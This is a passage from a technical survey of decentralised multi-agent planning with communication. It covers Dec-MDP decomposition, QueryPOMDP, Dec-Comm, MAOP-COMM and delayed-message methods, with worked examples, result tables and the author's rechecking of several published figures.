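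Independent transitions also help when agents must learn what their actions do. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) studies this for agents with individual rewards, such as robots that cover an area together but have their own travel and energy costs. The goal is to find equilibrium policies, which may not be the best for a team, as the rovers' value of 16.75 shows.

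### Teams with a goal

In a goal-oriented Dec-MDP, the team earns a reward only if it is in one of a set of goal states when time runs out. Every action has a cost, except that an agent that has reached its part of a goal can wait there at no cost.

Having a goal does not by itself make planning easier. The problem is still NEXP-complete without independence, because the tiling construction can be changed to end in a goal state whenever the agents' answers pass the check. It becomes P-complete if there is independence, a single goal and an equal cost for every action, since each agent can then take its own quickest route. Goldman and Zilberstein require equal costs because an agent that is unlikely to arrive in time might otherwise do better by giving up and taking lower-cost actions.

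When there are several possible goals, an agent may want to change its destination on the way, even if it hears nothing from its partner. Suppose a robot falls so far behind that it can no longer reach the agreed meeting place in time, but can still reach another place on its partner's route. If the partner might also have got stuck there, turning aside gives the robot a chance of meeting it that continuing would not.

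Goldman and Zilberstein give a condition that rules this out. For each goal, they compute the quickest route for each agent and the value of the resulting pair of routes. Let i be the goal with the best pair. At every state that agent 1 can reach on its way to i, continuing must be worth at least as much as switching to any other goal j:

(expected reward − cost of continuing to i) ≥ (expected reward − cost of switching to j).

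Both sides assume that agent 2 keeps heading for i, and both include the chance that the agents end up together at some other goal. If the same also holds for agent 2, the best pair of routes is the best joint policy, and the team can find it in polynomial time by solving two single-agent MDPs for each goal and comparing the results.

This approach does not cover teams that can exchange messages, because a message may reveal that a different meeting place has become better. Goldman and Zilberstein classify the goal-oriented problem with independence and messages as NP-complete, like the general problem with independence. Messages do not return the complexity to NEXP, because an agent only has to remember the last exchange, its current state and the time, so its table is larger but still polynomial in size.

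### Working alone between exchanges

An exchange reveals the full state, so it is a natural place to divide the mission. In *Communication-Based Decomposition Mechanisms for Decentralized MDPs*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2008) compute in advance a mapping that assigns each agent a separate course of action for every possible full state. Each agent follows its course alone until one of them starts a joint exchange. Both agents then abandon their current courses and follow the new ones that the mapping assigns for the revealed state.

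The formal model is a decentralised semi-Markov decision process with communication, or Dec-SMDP-Com, written ⟨M, Opt₁, Opt₂, Pᴺ, Rᴺ⟩. "Semi-Markov" means that the time between decisions can vary.

- M is the underlying Dec-MDP with messages.
- Opt₁ and Opt₂ are the available courses of action, called options. An option chooses an action from the agent's local state and the time, and ends with an exchange or at the end of the mission.
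- Pᴺ is the probability that the next exchange comes after exactly N steps and finds the team in a particular state.
- Rᴺ is the expected reward up to that exchange, including what the exchange costs.

Either agent may start the exchange, so the probability that it happens after N steps in state (s₁′, s₂′) is

C₁ × L₂ + L₁ × C₂ − C₁ × C₂.

Lᵢ is the probability that agent i is then in state sᵢ′ and has not called an exchange earlier. Cᵢ is the probability that it is in that state and calls one at that moment. The last term avoids double-counting the case in which both agents call.

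The team chooses options only when both agents know the full state, so the Dec-SMDP-Com is an ordinary MDP whose actions are pairs of options. Solving it takes time polynomial in the size of that MDP, but the number of options can be enormous.

Goldman and Zilberstein's general search adapts a method that Eric Hansen developed in 1997 for a single agent that incurs a penalty each time it observes. The search starts with any pair of options for each state and computes the pair's value. It then builds alternative pairs one step at a time, estimating what each could achieve if the agents learned the full state without penalty at the end of the part built so far. It drops a pair when this optimistic estimate is no better than the current value, and it repeats the process until it finds no improvement.

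The search finds the best decomposition but is impractical even for small problems. With 100 locations and 6 choices for each agent, expanding one pair could add up to 36 to the power of 100ᵀ⁻¹ new pairs. Goldman and Zilberstein conclude that finding the best decomposition is harder than solving the original problem. The difficulty seems to come from the search rather than the problem, because the search treats options as trees that branch on every possible sequence of local states. By the definition above, an option depends only on the current local state and the time, so a table of polynomial size can hold it.

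### Giving each agent a local goal

A second algorithm considers only options that head for a local goal, such as a cell on the grid. For every full state and time, it chooses a goal for each agent and a number of steps, k. Each agent takes the quickest route towards its goal for k steps, and then the agents exchange information, whether or not they have arrived. The algorithm tries all combinations of goals and k. For each one, it adds the expected cost of the k steps, the cost of the exchange and the value of the states that the agents may have reached. This takes polynomial time and should find the best plan of this form.

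The algorithm can also handle tasks that are almost independent. Let Δ be the most that one agent's choice of goal can add to the other's cost of reaching its own. If the algorithm ignores this interference, its plan is at most 2TΔ worse than the best one, where T is the horizon. With T = 10 and Δ = 0.5, this bound is 10, so the guarantee is useful only when the interference is slight or the horizon is short.

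Goldman and Zilberstein tested the algorithm on two machines, one making boxes and the other filling bags with cereal, over ten steps. A box could be sold only with a matching bag. Each machine lost 1 point per step for its actions, and each matched pair earned 1 point. When both machines succeeded 80 per cent of the time, exchanging information at every step without a penalty gave a score of −11.00. They also tested exchanges that carried a penalty.

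| Cost of an exchange | Exchange every step | Local-goal algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −12.01 | −12.45 |
| 1 | −21.00 | −17.91 |
| 10 | −110.96 | −81.80 |

Choosing when to exchange information scored better than exchanging it at every step, except when the penalty per exchange was lowest. But the last result, −81.80, cannot be the best available. The machines lost only 20 points in total for their actions, so two machines that never exchanged information would have scored at least −20 even if they had sold nothing. The score of −81.80 implies about seven exchanges at 10 points each. Goldman and Zilberstein did not include a team that never exchanged information in this test.

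### When should the robots compare positions?

If a designer has already decided what the agents do after each exchange, only the timing of exchanges is left to choose. For each state, Goldman and Zilberstein's greedy method compares the expected cost of never exchanging again with that of exchanging just once more, t steps from now, and stores the best t in a table. The agents use the same table after every exchange, so they may exchange several times even though each calculation allows for only one. Computing the table also takes polynomial time. In *Goal-oriented Dec-MDPs with Direct Communication*, Goldman and Zilberstein compute the optimal timing for one class of goal-oriented problems, called monotonic, by working backwards from the end.

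The greedy method was tested on the meeting problem with a 10 × 10 grid. After every exchange, both robots headed for the midpoint of a shortest path between them. If moves succeeded 40 per cent of the time and the robots were 5 cells apart at the last exchange, the table set the next exchange for step 4 when the penalty for an exchange was 1 point, and for step 9 when it was 10. If they were 12 cells apart and the penalty was 10, they waited until step 16.

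The next table gives average scores, with the average number of exchanges in brackets. The team loses 2 points for each step before the meeting. Goldman and Zilberstein calculated the scores in the "never" column from a formula and simulated 1,000 runs for each of the others. The "silent runs" come from a rule that a robot calls an exchange when it gets close to the midpoint. At a cost of 10, the best version of this rule led to no exchanges.

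| Chance that a move succeeds | Never exchange | Silent runs | Exchange every step, free | Greedy, cost 0.1 | Greedy, cost 1 | Greedy, cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −104.93 | −69.29 | −62.87 (31.4) | −63.76 (21.1) | −63.84 (6.7) | −68.95 (0.4) |
| 0.4 | −51.45 | −40.52 | −37.33 (18.7) | −37.34 (12.0) | −37.77 (3.9) | −40.59 (0.4) |
| 0.6 | −33.50 | −28.19 | −26.44 (13.4) | −26.67 (8.3) | −27.16 (2.0) | −28.91 (0.3) |
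| 0.8 | −24.32 | −21.12 | −20.58 (10.3) | −20.70 (4.6) | −21.30 (1.3) | −22.17 (0.3) |

Two problems with the figures weaken the case that a few exchanges achieve almost as much as constant free communication and far more than silence, as they seem to. First, robots that made no exchanges scored −69.29 in the simulation but −104.93 according to the formula, although they were heading for the same midpoint in both cases. The simulated silent runs are therefore a fairer comparison for the other simulations.

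Second, the greedy scores appear to leave out the cost of the exchanges. If the score in the first row included 6.7 exchanges at 1 point each, movement alone would cost only 57.1 points. That is less than the 62.87 points with free exchanges at every step, which should be the lowest possible.

Subtracting the cost of the exchanges reduces the greedy method's advantage. At a cost of 0.1, it is still 3.4 points better than the silent runs when moves succeed 20 per cent of the time, but no better when they succeed 80 per cent of the time. At a cost of 1, it is between 1 and 1.5 points worse than the silent runs in every row. Exchanging at every step would be worse still at that cost, scoring about −94 in the first row and −31 in the last. The experiment therefore supports choosing when to exchange over exchanging at every step if exchanges have a cost, but it supports communicating at all only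 when that cost is very low.

The greedy method may lose some of the benefit by fixing the time of the next exchange in advance. A robot with unusually bad luck cannot call early, and its partner cannot infer anything about its progress from its silence. The two defenders in Sudhakara and colleagues' model decide whether to call based on what they currently see, so either can call early and each can learn something from the other's silence.

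### Asking only near the doorway

Many tasks are independent except in a few places. *QueryPOMDP* (Melo, Spaan and Witwicki) gives the example of two robots that start on opposite sides of a wall and must swap sides through a narrow doorway. They can ignore each other almost everywhere, but a collision in the doorway carries a large penalty and makes their moves more likely to fail.

Mostafa and Lesser had planned communication in advance for problems with this kind of structure in 2009. According to Melo and colleagues, they did so alongside the planning of actions, so the cost of communicating did not directly affect the score for the task. QueryPOMDP chooses movements and questions together, in three steps:

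1. It computes the best joint policy for a team in which every robot always sees the full state. This is an ordinary MDP.
2. For each robot, it assumes that the other follows this policy. The robot then faces a POMDP in which it chooses a movement and whether to ask for the other's position. Asking has a cost and may produce no answer.
3. It solves each robot's POMDP separately with a standard approximate solver.

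The assumption in the second step is not quite true, because the other robot doesn't see everything either. But this matters little where the robots can ignore each other, and near the doorway they can ask each other questions. In a version of the doorway problem with unreliable movement, the robot asked in almost every part of its route when there was no penalty for asking. When each question carried a penalty of 0.3 points, it asked only near the doorway, before going through.

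Melo and colleagues tested the method on eight maps, with 100 trials of 250 steps on each. The robots earned 10 points for reaching a goal and lost 20 for being in the same narrow place. They lost 0.1 points for asking a question, which was answered 80 per cent of the time in certain areas and never elsewhere. The discount factor was 0.95. In the last column of the table, both robots always see the full state without a penalty.

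| Map | QueryPOMDP | Never ask | Ask every step | Full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 5.13 | −1.83 | 1.96 | 5.79 |
| Map 2 | 3.60 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| Map 3 | 6.16 | 1.92 | 3.28 | 6.61 |
| Pentagon | 6.44 | 5.64 | 5.04 | 7.61 |
| CIT | 5.26 | 5.31 | 3.29 | 5.31 |
| ISR | 6.76 | 6.66 | 4.78 | 6.82 |
| MIT | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1.12 | 3.18 |
| SUNY | 5.33 | 5.28 | 3.30 | 5.30 |

The first three maps are small, and the robots often get in each other's way. On these maps, asking selectively was much better than never asking. On the last four, the robots rarely met, and QueryPOMDP did about as well as robots that never asked.

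The robots apparently kept asking after they had reached their goals, which makes asking at every step look worse than it needs to. Over 250 steps, the discounted penalty for the questions is 0.1 / (1 − 0.95) = 2 points, roughly the whole difference between always and never asking on the last four maps. Even with those 2 points added back, asking at every step would score lower than QueryPOMDP on Maps 1 and 3, but higher on Map 2 and Pentagon.

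Melo and colleagues also tested QueryPOMDP on a firefighting problem in which agents could ask questions, but lost points for asking and never got an answer. The agents learned not to ask and scored −7.68 over six steps, compared with −7.18 for the best possible plan.

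## How can an agent decide during execution whether to speak?

A plan that covers messages in advance has to specify what each agent does after every message it might receive. If agents may report everything they have seen, the number of possible messages grows exponentially with time. After ten steps without communication, an agent with 5 possible observations could have seen any of nearly 10 million sequences, and two such agents could have seen any of about 95 trillion pairs. In *Execution-Time Communication Decisions for Coordination of Multi-Agent Teams*, Roth (2007) concludes that models like the Dec-POMDP-Com are useful for proving theorems but cannot handle arbitrary messages in practice.

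Alternatively, the planner can solve a POMDP by assuming that agents can communicate without limit, and the agents can decide during the mission which messages to send. Each agent then only has to judge whether to report what it has actually seen.

Planning as if messages carried no penalty can leave agents badly placed when they later decide whether to speak. *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* (Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis, 2006) gives an example in which two agents want to meet in "heaven", which is either on the left or on the right, and a visit to a priest reveals which. If messages carry no penalty, only one agent should visit the priest and tell the other. If the penalty for a message is greater than that for a second visit, both should go. A team that plans without the message penalty sends one agent, and by the time that agent considers the penalty,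 its partner may be far from the priest. Spaan and colleagues therefore make messages part of each agent's policy, but they can solve the resulting model only approximately.

Deciding online also creates a coordination problem. A plan for a single controller gives a joint action for each joint belief, which is the probability distribution over states given all the agents' observations. Agents that have not shared their observations hold different beliefs, so each may carry out its part of a different joint action.

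In a Dec-MDP, an agent can sometimes work out by itself that it doesn't need to speak. Roth describes a 2002 method by Xuan and Lesser in which each agent lists all the states the team might be in. If the centralised plan gives the agent the same action in every one of them, it acts without speaking. Otherwise it calls for a joint exchange of information. This guarantees that the agents follow the centralised plan, but an agent may call for an exchange even when the choice between its actions hardly matters.

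### A tree that every agent can compute

Roth, Simmons and Veloso (2005), in *Reasoning About Joint Beliefs for Execution-Time Communication Decisions*, avoid conflicting actions by having agents choose them only from common information. Their algorithm is called Dec-Comm, and Roth's thesis describes it in detail under the name ACE-PJB-COMM. It repeats the following steps:

1. Every agent keeps the same tree, with a branch for each sequence of joint observations that the team may have had. Each leaf holds the probability of its sequence and the joint belief that would result from it.
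2. Every agent finds the joint action with the highest expected reward, averaged over all the leaves. They all get the same answer, because they use the same tree and break ties in the same way.
3. Each agent makes a private copy of the tree and removes the leaves that contradict its own observations. It then works out which joint action the team would choose if it revealed those observations.
4. If that action differs from the one in step 2, the agent uses its private tree to compare their expected rewards. It broadcasts its observations if the difference is greater than the cost of a message.
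5. When a broadcast arrives, all the agents remove the leaves that contradict it and repeat steps 2 to 4. Once nobody has anything more to send, they act and add the next possible observations to the tree.

Nayyar and colleagues describe a coordinator that gives each agent a prescription, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what the agent has privately seen. If the coordinator names actions instead, an agent must ignore what it has seen until it has told the others, even when acting on it would be safe.

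### One cycle of the tiger problem

Nair and colleagues adapted the two-agent tiger problem from an older single-agent problem in 2003. In Roth's version, each agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.7 when both agents listen. Listening costs the team 2 points. The team earns 20 points if both agents open the treasure's door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. After any door opens, the tiger moves to a random side. The discount factor is 0.9.

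At the start, both sides are equally likely and the agents listen. The tree then has four leaves. With probability 0.29 both agents have heard the tiger on the left, with probability 0.29 both have heard it on the right, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.21. If both heard it on the left, the probability that it is there is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.845.

In the mixed cases it is still 0.5. Since left and right are balanced in the shared tree, the agents would listen again.

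Suppose agent 1 has heard the tiger on the left. In agent 1's private tree, agent 2 has heard the same with probability 0.58 and the opposite with probability 0.42. Listening is still the best action, so agent 1 stays silent. After both have listened again, the shared tree has 16 leaves. If agent 1 hears the tiger on the left a second time, opening the right-hand door becomes the best action in its private tree. The table gives the expected rewards according to Roth's figures, from which the 24.08 follows.

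| Tree | Both listen | Both open the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, after one step | 29.20 | 10.08 |
| Agent 1's, after hearing left once | 29.20 | 24.08 |
| Agent 1's, after hearing left twice | 32.76 | 34.22 |

Agent 1 now expects to gain 34.22 − 32.76 = 1.46 points by reporting what it has heard, so it sends a message if the penalty for doing so is less than that. If agent 2 has heard one sound from each side, it then stays silent and both agents open the right-hand door. If agent 2 has heard the tiger twice on the right, it broadcasts this, the evidence cancels out, and they listen again.

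Roth's rewards in this example seem too high. Let V be the value of starting with no information. After listening once, the agents either agree and open a door, which earns 9.14 points on average before the problem resets, or disagree and are back where they started. So

V = −2 + 0.9 × (0.58 × (9.14 + 0.9V) + 0.42V),

which gives V = 18.2, whereas the figures in the table imply 27.9. With the lower value, agent 1's message is worth about 0.7 points instead of 1.46. Its decisions stay the same as long as messages cost less than 0.7.

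### What Dec-Comm achieved

Roth simulated 20,000 six-step missions. The rewards in the table exclude the penalty for sending messages. The last row shows how much a team would lose by listening at every step, as Dec-Comm's agents do in this problem if they cannot send messages.

| Team | Average reward | Messages per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Share every observation | 7.14 | 10 |
| Dec-Comm | 5.31 | 1.77 |
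| Speak at random | −2.18 | 2.31 |
| Never speak | −9.37 | 0 |

Dec-Comm scored 1.83 points less than full sharing but sent about 8 fewer messages, so it does better overall if the penalty per message is more than about 0.22 points. The random team sent more messages and scored much worse, so the timing of the messages clearly mattered. The last row overstates the benefit of communication, because a plan designed for agents that cannot communicate would let them act on their own observations.

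A second test, on a shared broadcast channel, is less convincing. Dec-Comm matched the reward of full sharing, earning 5.23 with 7.62 messages instead of 18. But the team that spoke at random earned 5.26 with 7.74 messages. Choosing when to speak therefore brought no extra reward in that problem, although Dec-Comm's messages contained fewer observations.

### Where the rule goes wrong

Dec-Comm did worse than full sharing in the tiger problem partly because it values each agent's message separately. After one step, neither agent can change the team's action by reporting a single sound, so both stay silent. But if agent 1 reported its sound and agent 2 replied whenever it had heard the same sound, they could open a door immediately in 58 per cent of cases. With V = 18.2, the team would gain about 1.3 points on average, before the cost of the messages.

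Dec-Comm also makes no use of silence as evidence, so it keeps all 16 leaves of the tree even when silence rules most of them out. If the penalty for sending a message is close to zero, an agent that has heard the same side twice will speak after the second step. When both agents are silent, each must have heard one sound from each side, so only 4 leaves are still possible. All four give a joint belief of 0.5, and the agents could replace the whole tree with that single belief.

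The observations that agents report can be a biased sample, because an agent speaks only when its observations would change the team's action. If one agent reports a rare misleading observation, teammates with weak evidence against it may not reply, because none of them could change the action back alone. Roth notes that random communication can do better than Dec-Comm in some problems.

Memory is another limit, because the tree grows exponentially until an agent speaks. Roth uses a particle filter, which replaces the tree with a fixed number of randomly sampled histories. The agents need synchronised random number generators so that they all draw the same histories. In the six-step tiger problem, results were clearly worse than the full tree's with 500 samples, but close to them with 5,000.

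Agents can also save bandwidth by sending only part of their observation history. In the tiger problem, sounds heard before a door was last opened are useless, and a sound from the left cancels out one from the right. Roth's follow-up algorithm therefore selects the most valuable observations to send.

*Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* goes further.

In this 2024 paper, agents send only the joint action they would suggest. If an agent suggests opening the right-hand door, its partner can infer that the agent has good evidence of a tiger on the left, and can discard every belief that would not lead to that suggestion. The method performed about as well as full sharing in problems where suggestions ruled out enough beliefs.

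### Speaking when an observation does not fit

*Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2009) takes a different approach to both acting and speaking. It presents the MAOP-COMM algorithm, and its journal version is *Online planning for multi-agent systems with bounded communication* (2011).

The agents keep a shared pool of possible histories, as in Dec-Comm, but use it to choose a joint policy instead of a single joint action. Each agent then picks its own action based on what it has seen, so private observations are useful even without messages. Every agent finds the policy by running the same search, which improves one agent's part at a time and restarts from random points. The agents share a random seed, so they all reach the same result.

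To limit memory use, the agents merge histories that lead to the same future policy. Wu and colleagues prove that merging loses nothing if those policies are optimal for the rest of the mission. In practice, the algorithm compares only the next action. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard one sound from the left and an agent that has heard one from the right would both listen next, so the algorithm would merge their histories, although they may later require opening different doors.

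Such mistakes can make the pool misleading, and the agents communicate to repair it. An agent asks to communicate when its latest observation has a probability below a threshold ε according to every matching belief in the pool. The agents then exchange their histories and replace the pool with the actual joint history. If the channel is busy, they keep using the old pool and communicate later.

This rule detects errors in the pool but does not estimate what a message is worth. With the threshold of 0.01 that Wu and colleagues used, agents in Roth's tiger problem would never speak while listening, because even the least likely pair of sounds has a probability of at least 0.09. A designer has to adapt the threshold to the sensor noise.

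The next table gives average rewards over 20 runs of 100 steps, with the share of steps that included communication in brackets. Sending messages does not reduce the reward. In grid soccer, two agents play against one opponent, and the larger version has 16,131 states.

| Problem | MAOP-COMM | Dec-Comm with 100 samples | MAOP-COMM without messages | Share everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 90.35 (0%) | 90.0 (0%) | 89.95 | 90.6 |
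| Meeting on a grid | 17.1 (12%) | 14.9 (78%) | 15.3 | 24.7 |
| Box pushing | 441.95 (12%) | 296.5 (60%) | −16.0 | 880.5 |
| Soccer, 2 × 3 | 1,933.9 (15%) | 1,441.6 (31%) | 1,157.8 | 1,933.6 |
| Soccer, 3 × 3 | 1,679.5 (27%) | 1,044.4 (71%) | 803.6 | 1,808.2 |

MAOP-COMM earned more than Dec-Comm in every problem at this horizon and communicated less in all but the first. In box pushing, however, MAOP-COMM earned only half as much as a team that shared everything. Over 10 steps of box pushing, Dec-Comm earned 85.2 and MAOP-COMM 67.5, but Dec-Comm communicated in 68 per cent of steps and MAOP-COMM in 10.5 per cent. Dec-Comm would be the better choice there if each step with communication reduced the total reward by less than about 3 points.

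The comparison used far fewer samples for Dec-Comm than the 5,000 that worked well in the tiger problem. Wu and colleagues report that, in their problems, using more than 100 samples slowed Dec-Comm without substantially changing the reward.

### The myopic rule

Becker, Carlin and colleagues study a simpler rule for Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and joint exchanges. An agent compares the expected reward if the team exchanges information now with the expected reward if it never does so again, and calls an exchange if the difference is greater than the penalty for communicating. The rule is myopic because the agent assumes there will be no later chance to communicate. The agent also assumes that its partner will not call an exchange.

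An agent that ignores later chances to communicate can send unnecessary messages. Suppose two agents must each go to site A or site B tomorrow, and earn 10 points if both choose the good one. They have agreed on A. Agent 1 learns today that B is the good site with probability 0.7, and will know for certain which site is good tomorrow, before they leave. Sending a message deducts 2 points.

- If agent 1 sends a message today and never again, the team expects 7 − 2 = 5 points.
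- If it never sends a message, the team expects 3 points.
- If it waits until tomorrow and sends a message only if B is the good site, the team expects 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 8.6 points.

The myopic rule compares only the first two options, so agent 1 speaks today. Even if it can send a correction tomorrow, the team expects 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 7.4 points, 1.2 less than if it had waited.

To correct this error, the agent has to compare speaking now with speaking later. Looking one step ahead is enough in this example, but in a longer mission the agent must consider what it might learn at each later step, so the calculation grows quickly. Goldman and Zilberstein's greedy timetable is a compromise that looks ahead to only one more exchange.

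The other error appeared earlier in the example of matching samples, where agent 2 asks what agent 1 has found, although the team would do better on average if it waited for a call. An agent can correct this error by accounting for the probability that its partner will speak, and by updating its belief if the partner does not. But the agents' rules must be compatible, because if each stays silent expecting the other to call, neither will. They can avoid this by agreeing in advance which of them calls in which situations, as the two defenders do in Sudhakara and colleagues' model.

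With joint exchanges, both errors make silence look worse than it is, so agents speak too often. Roth points out that with one-way messages, ignoring the partner's messages can also make speaking look worse than it is, because two reports may be useful together when neither is useful alone. Dec-Comm makes this mistake after the first sound in the tiger problem. It also makes the opposite assumption about the future, that all later communication will be free. This can make waiting look too attractive, because the agent expects to receive its partner's observations at the next step without a penalty.

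### Choosing the same action from different data

Dec-Comm prevents conflicts by making agents ignore their private observations. In *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025), each agent instead uses its own data and calculates how likely its partner is to choose the same joint action. That action should also be the one the team would choose if it pooled all its data.

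Suppose two robots are looking for fires and will both go to whichever of two cells the team is less sure about. At first, they are 80 per cent sure that the cell on the right is empty and 95 per cent sure that the cell below is on fire. Each robot has since made one observation of the right-hand cell, which is correct 75 per cent of the time, and has not shared it. Robot 1 saw no fire. The method takes it through three stages:

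1. **Which action is best?** Robot 1 is now 92 per cent sure that the right-hand cell is empty, so on its own data it would go right. If its partner also saw no fire, the pooled figure would be 97 per cent and both should go down. The probability that its partner saw no fire is 0.71, so going down is the best joint action with probability 0.71. Robot 1 selects it if this is above a threshold of 1 − ε, and otherwise communicates.
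2. **Will the partner choose the same?** Robot 1 repeats the calculation from its partner's side for each observation the partner may have made. With ε = 0.3, a partner that saw no fire would also choose to go down, and one that saw a fire would choose to go right. The probability of agreement is therefore 0.71.
3. **Is sharing still worthwhile?** Robot 1 estimates how far the expected reward of the chosen action would change if it had its partner's data. If the average change, relative to the expected reward, is greater than a second threshold, δ, it asks for the data.

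The third stage makes sense because the reward in this task depends on how certain the robots are. A message can improve their knowledge of the fires even if it doesn't change where they go. In the tiger problem, by contrast, a message that changes no action earns nothing. (The formal definition of the rule triggers communication when the change is below δ, but the simulations do the reverse, which is evidently what the rule is meant to do.)

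### What the guarantee covers

If the probabilities in the first two stages are both 1, the robots are certain to choose the same joint action, and it is the best one given all their data. "Best" here refers to open-loop plans, which fix a sequence of actions regardless of what the robots observe along the way. The method is for two agents and assumes that shared data arrives instantly and without errors.

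When the probabilities are below 1, Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman multiply them to get the probability that the robots agree on the best action. This is not correct in general, because both events depend on what the partner has seen. In the example, the product is 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.51, but the true probability is 0.71, because going down is the best action in exactly the cases where the partner chooses it. In other problems the product can be too high. If the partner chose an action only when it was not the best one, the true probability would be 0, even with both factors positive. The sum of the two probabilities minus 1 is always a lower bound, and in the example it is 0.42.

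The method also becomes slow if the robots rarely share data, because the second stage considers every combination of what both may have seen. If each robot has ten unshared observations with two possible values each, there are about a million combinations.

### The fire-detection simulation

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman first tested the new method on a four-cell grid where neither robot had seen fire in the right-hand cell. Each robot chose to go right when it planned using only its own data. With the new method, the robots chose to go down, as they would have if they had pooled their data.

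They then ran 75 simulations on a 4 × 4 grid, with two unshared observations per robot and four rounds of planning. The reward measures certainty about the fires, and scores closer to zero are better. The "own data" column averages the two robots' scores, and the last column shows the score with all their data combined. RVerifyAC, an earlier method, checks whether the robots will agree but chooses actions based on each robot's own data.

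| Method | Rounds with conflicting choices | Rounds with communication | Score, own data | Score, combined data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 0% | 100% | −7.44 | −7.44 |
| Never communicate | 50% | 0% | −8.07 | −7.57 |
| RVerifyAC | 25% | 12.5% | −7.91 | −7.55 |
| New method, δ = 0.1 | 25% | 12.5% | −7.99 | −7.45 |
| New method, δ = 0.05 | 25% | 62.5% | −7.79 | −7.42 |

With δ = 0.1, the new method communicated as often as RVerifyAC and came closer to full sharing on the combined data, but the difference of 0.10 is small compared with the reported spread of more than 0.4 in each score. Lowering δ led to five times as many rounds with communication and improved the robots' own knowledge, but did not reduce the number of conflicts.

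The robots still made conflicting choices in a quarter of the rounds because ε was 0.8 in the test, which allowed a robot to select a joint action with only a 20 per cent chance of being the best. The simulation shows how the method behaves with this very weak guarantee. A stricter threshold would make the robots communicate more, but the larger test did not measure how much more.

### Which rule suits which team?

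| Method | An agent speaks when | Main assumptions | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Comm | Its report would change the joint action and gain more than it costs | Reliable broadcasts and a shared starting belief | The agents always choose the same joint action |
| MAOP-COMM | Its observation is very unlikely according to the shared pool | A shared pool and random seed | The agents compute the same joint policy, with no limit on the lost reward |
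| Myopic rule | An exchange now is better than never exchanging again | Independent transitions and joint exchanges | The right decision if this is the last chance to communicate and the partner will not call |
| Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman | No joint action is likely enough to be the best, or missing data could change the expected reward too much | Two agents and open-loop plans | The same, best action if both probabilities are 1 |

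Dec-Comm is the safest of these rules when conflicting actions are heavily penalised, as in the tiger problem, and messages are delivered reliably. MAOP-COMM is better when the agents can do useful work using only their own observations or may have to wait for a channel. Only Dec-Comm and the myopic rule include the cost of a message directly. For the other two, a designer who knows this cost still has to find thresholds that reflect it, for example by simulating the mission with several values.

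## What if messages arrive late, get lost or depend on where the agents are?

Most of the methods so far assume that a message arrives as soon as an agent sends it. Radio links drop packets and resend them, so a dropped message often arrives late. A link may also work in some places and not in others, so a robot has a reason to choose its route partly for the signal.

### One step behind

In the mildest case of delay, messages arrive one step late. At each step, every agent learns what the others observed and did one step earlier, and it has its own newest observation. All the agents can therefore compute the same joint belief for the previous step, and only their newest observations are still private.

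Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Dec-POMDPs with delayed communication* (2007), treat each step as a small team problem in which every agent sees one private signal and acts once. The plan gives each agent a rule β that maps its newest observation to an action. Let b be the joint belief at the previous step, a the joint action the team took then, and o the joint observation that followed. The value of taking a at b is

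Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + max over β { Σₒ P(o | b, a) × Q(b′, β(o)) },

where b′ is the updated belief and β(o) is the joint action that results when each agent applies its own rule to its own part of o. With instant messages the maximum would stand inside the sum, because the team could choose a separate joint action for every joint observation. Here it stands outside, because each agent must act before it knows the others' parts of o.

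In the tiger problem, an agent that never hears from its partner has 512 possible observation histories by the tenth step, and its policy needs an action for each. If messages arrive one step late, the policy at each belief only needs an action for each of the 2 sounds the agent may have just heard. With 3 actions available, each agent has 3² = 9 possible rules, so the planner has 81 pairs to compare at each belief.

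The agents could instead ignore their newest observations and act only on what they all know. Oliehoek and Spaan, in *Tree-Based Solution Methods for Multiagent POMDPs with Delayed Communication* (2012), use protection devices in a power grid to show why this can be a bad idea. The devices exchange readings with a known delay, but one that detects a broken cable has to react before the other readings arrive. Rules that ignore the newest observation are among the candidates for β, so a team that uses its private observations can't do worse than one that waits.

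### Comparing a million rules

Each of these one-step team problems is still NP-complete. The number of joint rules grows exponentially with the number of agents and of observations. In the box-pushing problem, each agent has 4 actions and 5 observations, so it has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible rules, and the two agents together have more than a million joint rules.

Oliehoek and Spaan save work by arranging the joint rules as a tree. Suppose two agents each have two actions, x and y, and two observations, 1 and 2. The planner first picks a joint action for the case where both observe 1, and has four options. It then turns to the case where the first agent observes 1 and the second observes 2. The first agent's action is already fixed, so two options remain. The next case also has two, and the last has one. Many branches of the tree lead to identical remaining problems, so the planner solves each of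 these once and stores the answer.

On a small meeting problem with a horizon of 2, this took 171 seconds, while going through the joint rules one by one took 382,093 seconds, or more than four days. The gain was much smaller on the tiger problem, which has few rules. At a horizon of 15, the time fell from 2.54 seconds to 0.98. Oliehoek and Spaan also tried a version that stores nothing and discards unpromising branches. It used less memory, but on the box-pushing problem it took more than three times as long as the one-by-one method.

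### Witsenhausen's claim

When messages take n steps to arrive, the agents share a record of everything that happened up to n steps ago, and each also remembers its own n latest observations and its recent actions. The shared record grows throughout the mission, so a planner needs a summary of it.

Witsenhausen (1971), in *Separation of estimation and control for discrete time systems*, claimed without proof that the agents could replace the whole shared record with a belief about the state n steps ago. Varaiya and Walrand (1978), in *On delayed sharing patterns*, proved the claim for a delay of one step and gave a counterexample for longer delays.

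The counterexample uses a delay of two steps and comes down to two random numbers, x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1 and with covariance 0.5. Agent 2 sees y and picks a number u. Agent 1 later picks a number v, and the team's cost is

(x + y − u − v)² + v².

By the time agent 1 picks v, x and y are common information, but u is too recent for agent 1 to have seen it. The best plan is for agent 2 to pick u = 1.5y, its best estimate of x + y. Agent 1 knows this rule and y, so it works out u and picks v = (x + y − u)/2, half of what is left.

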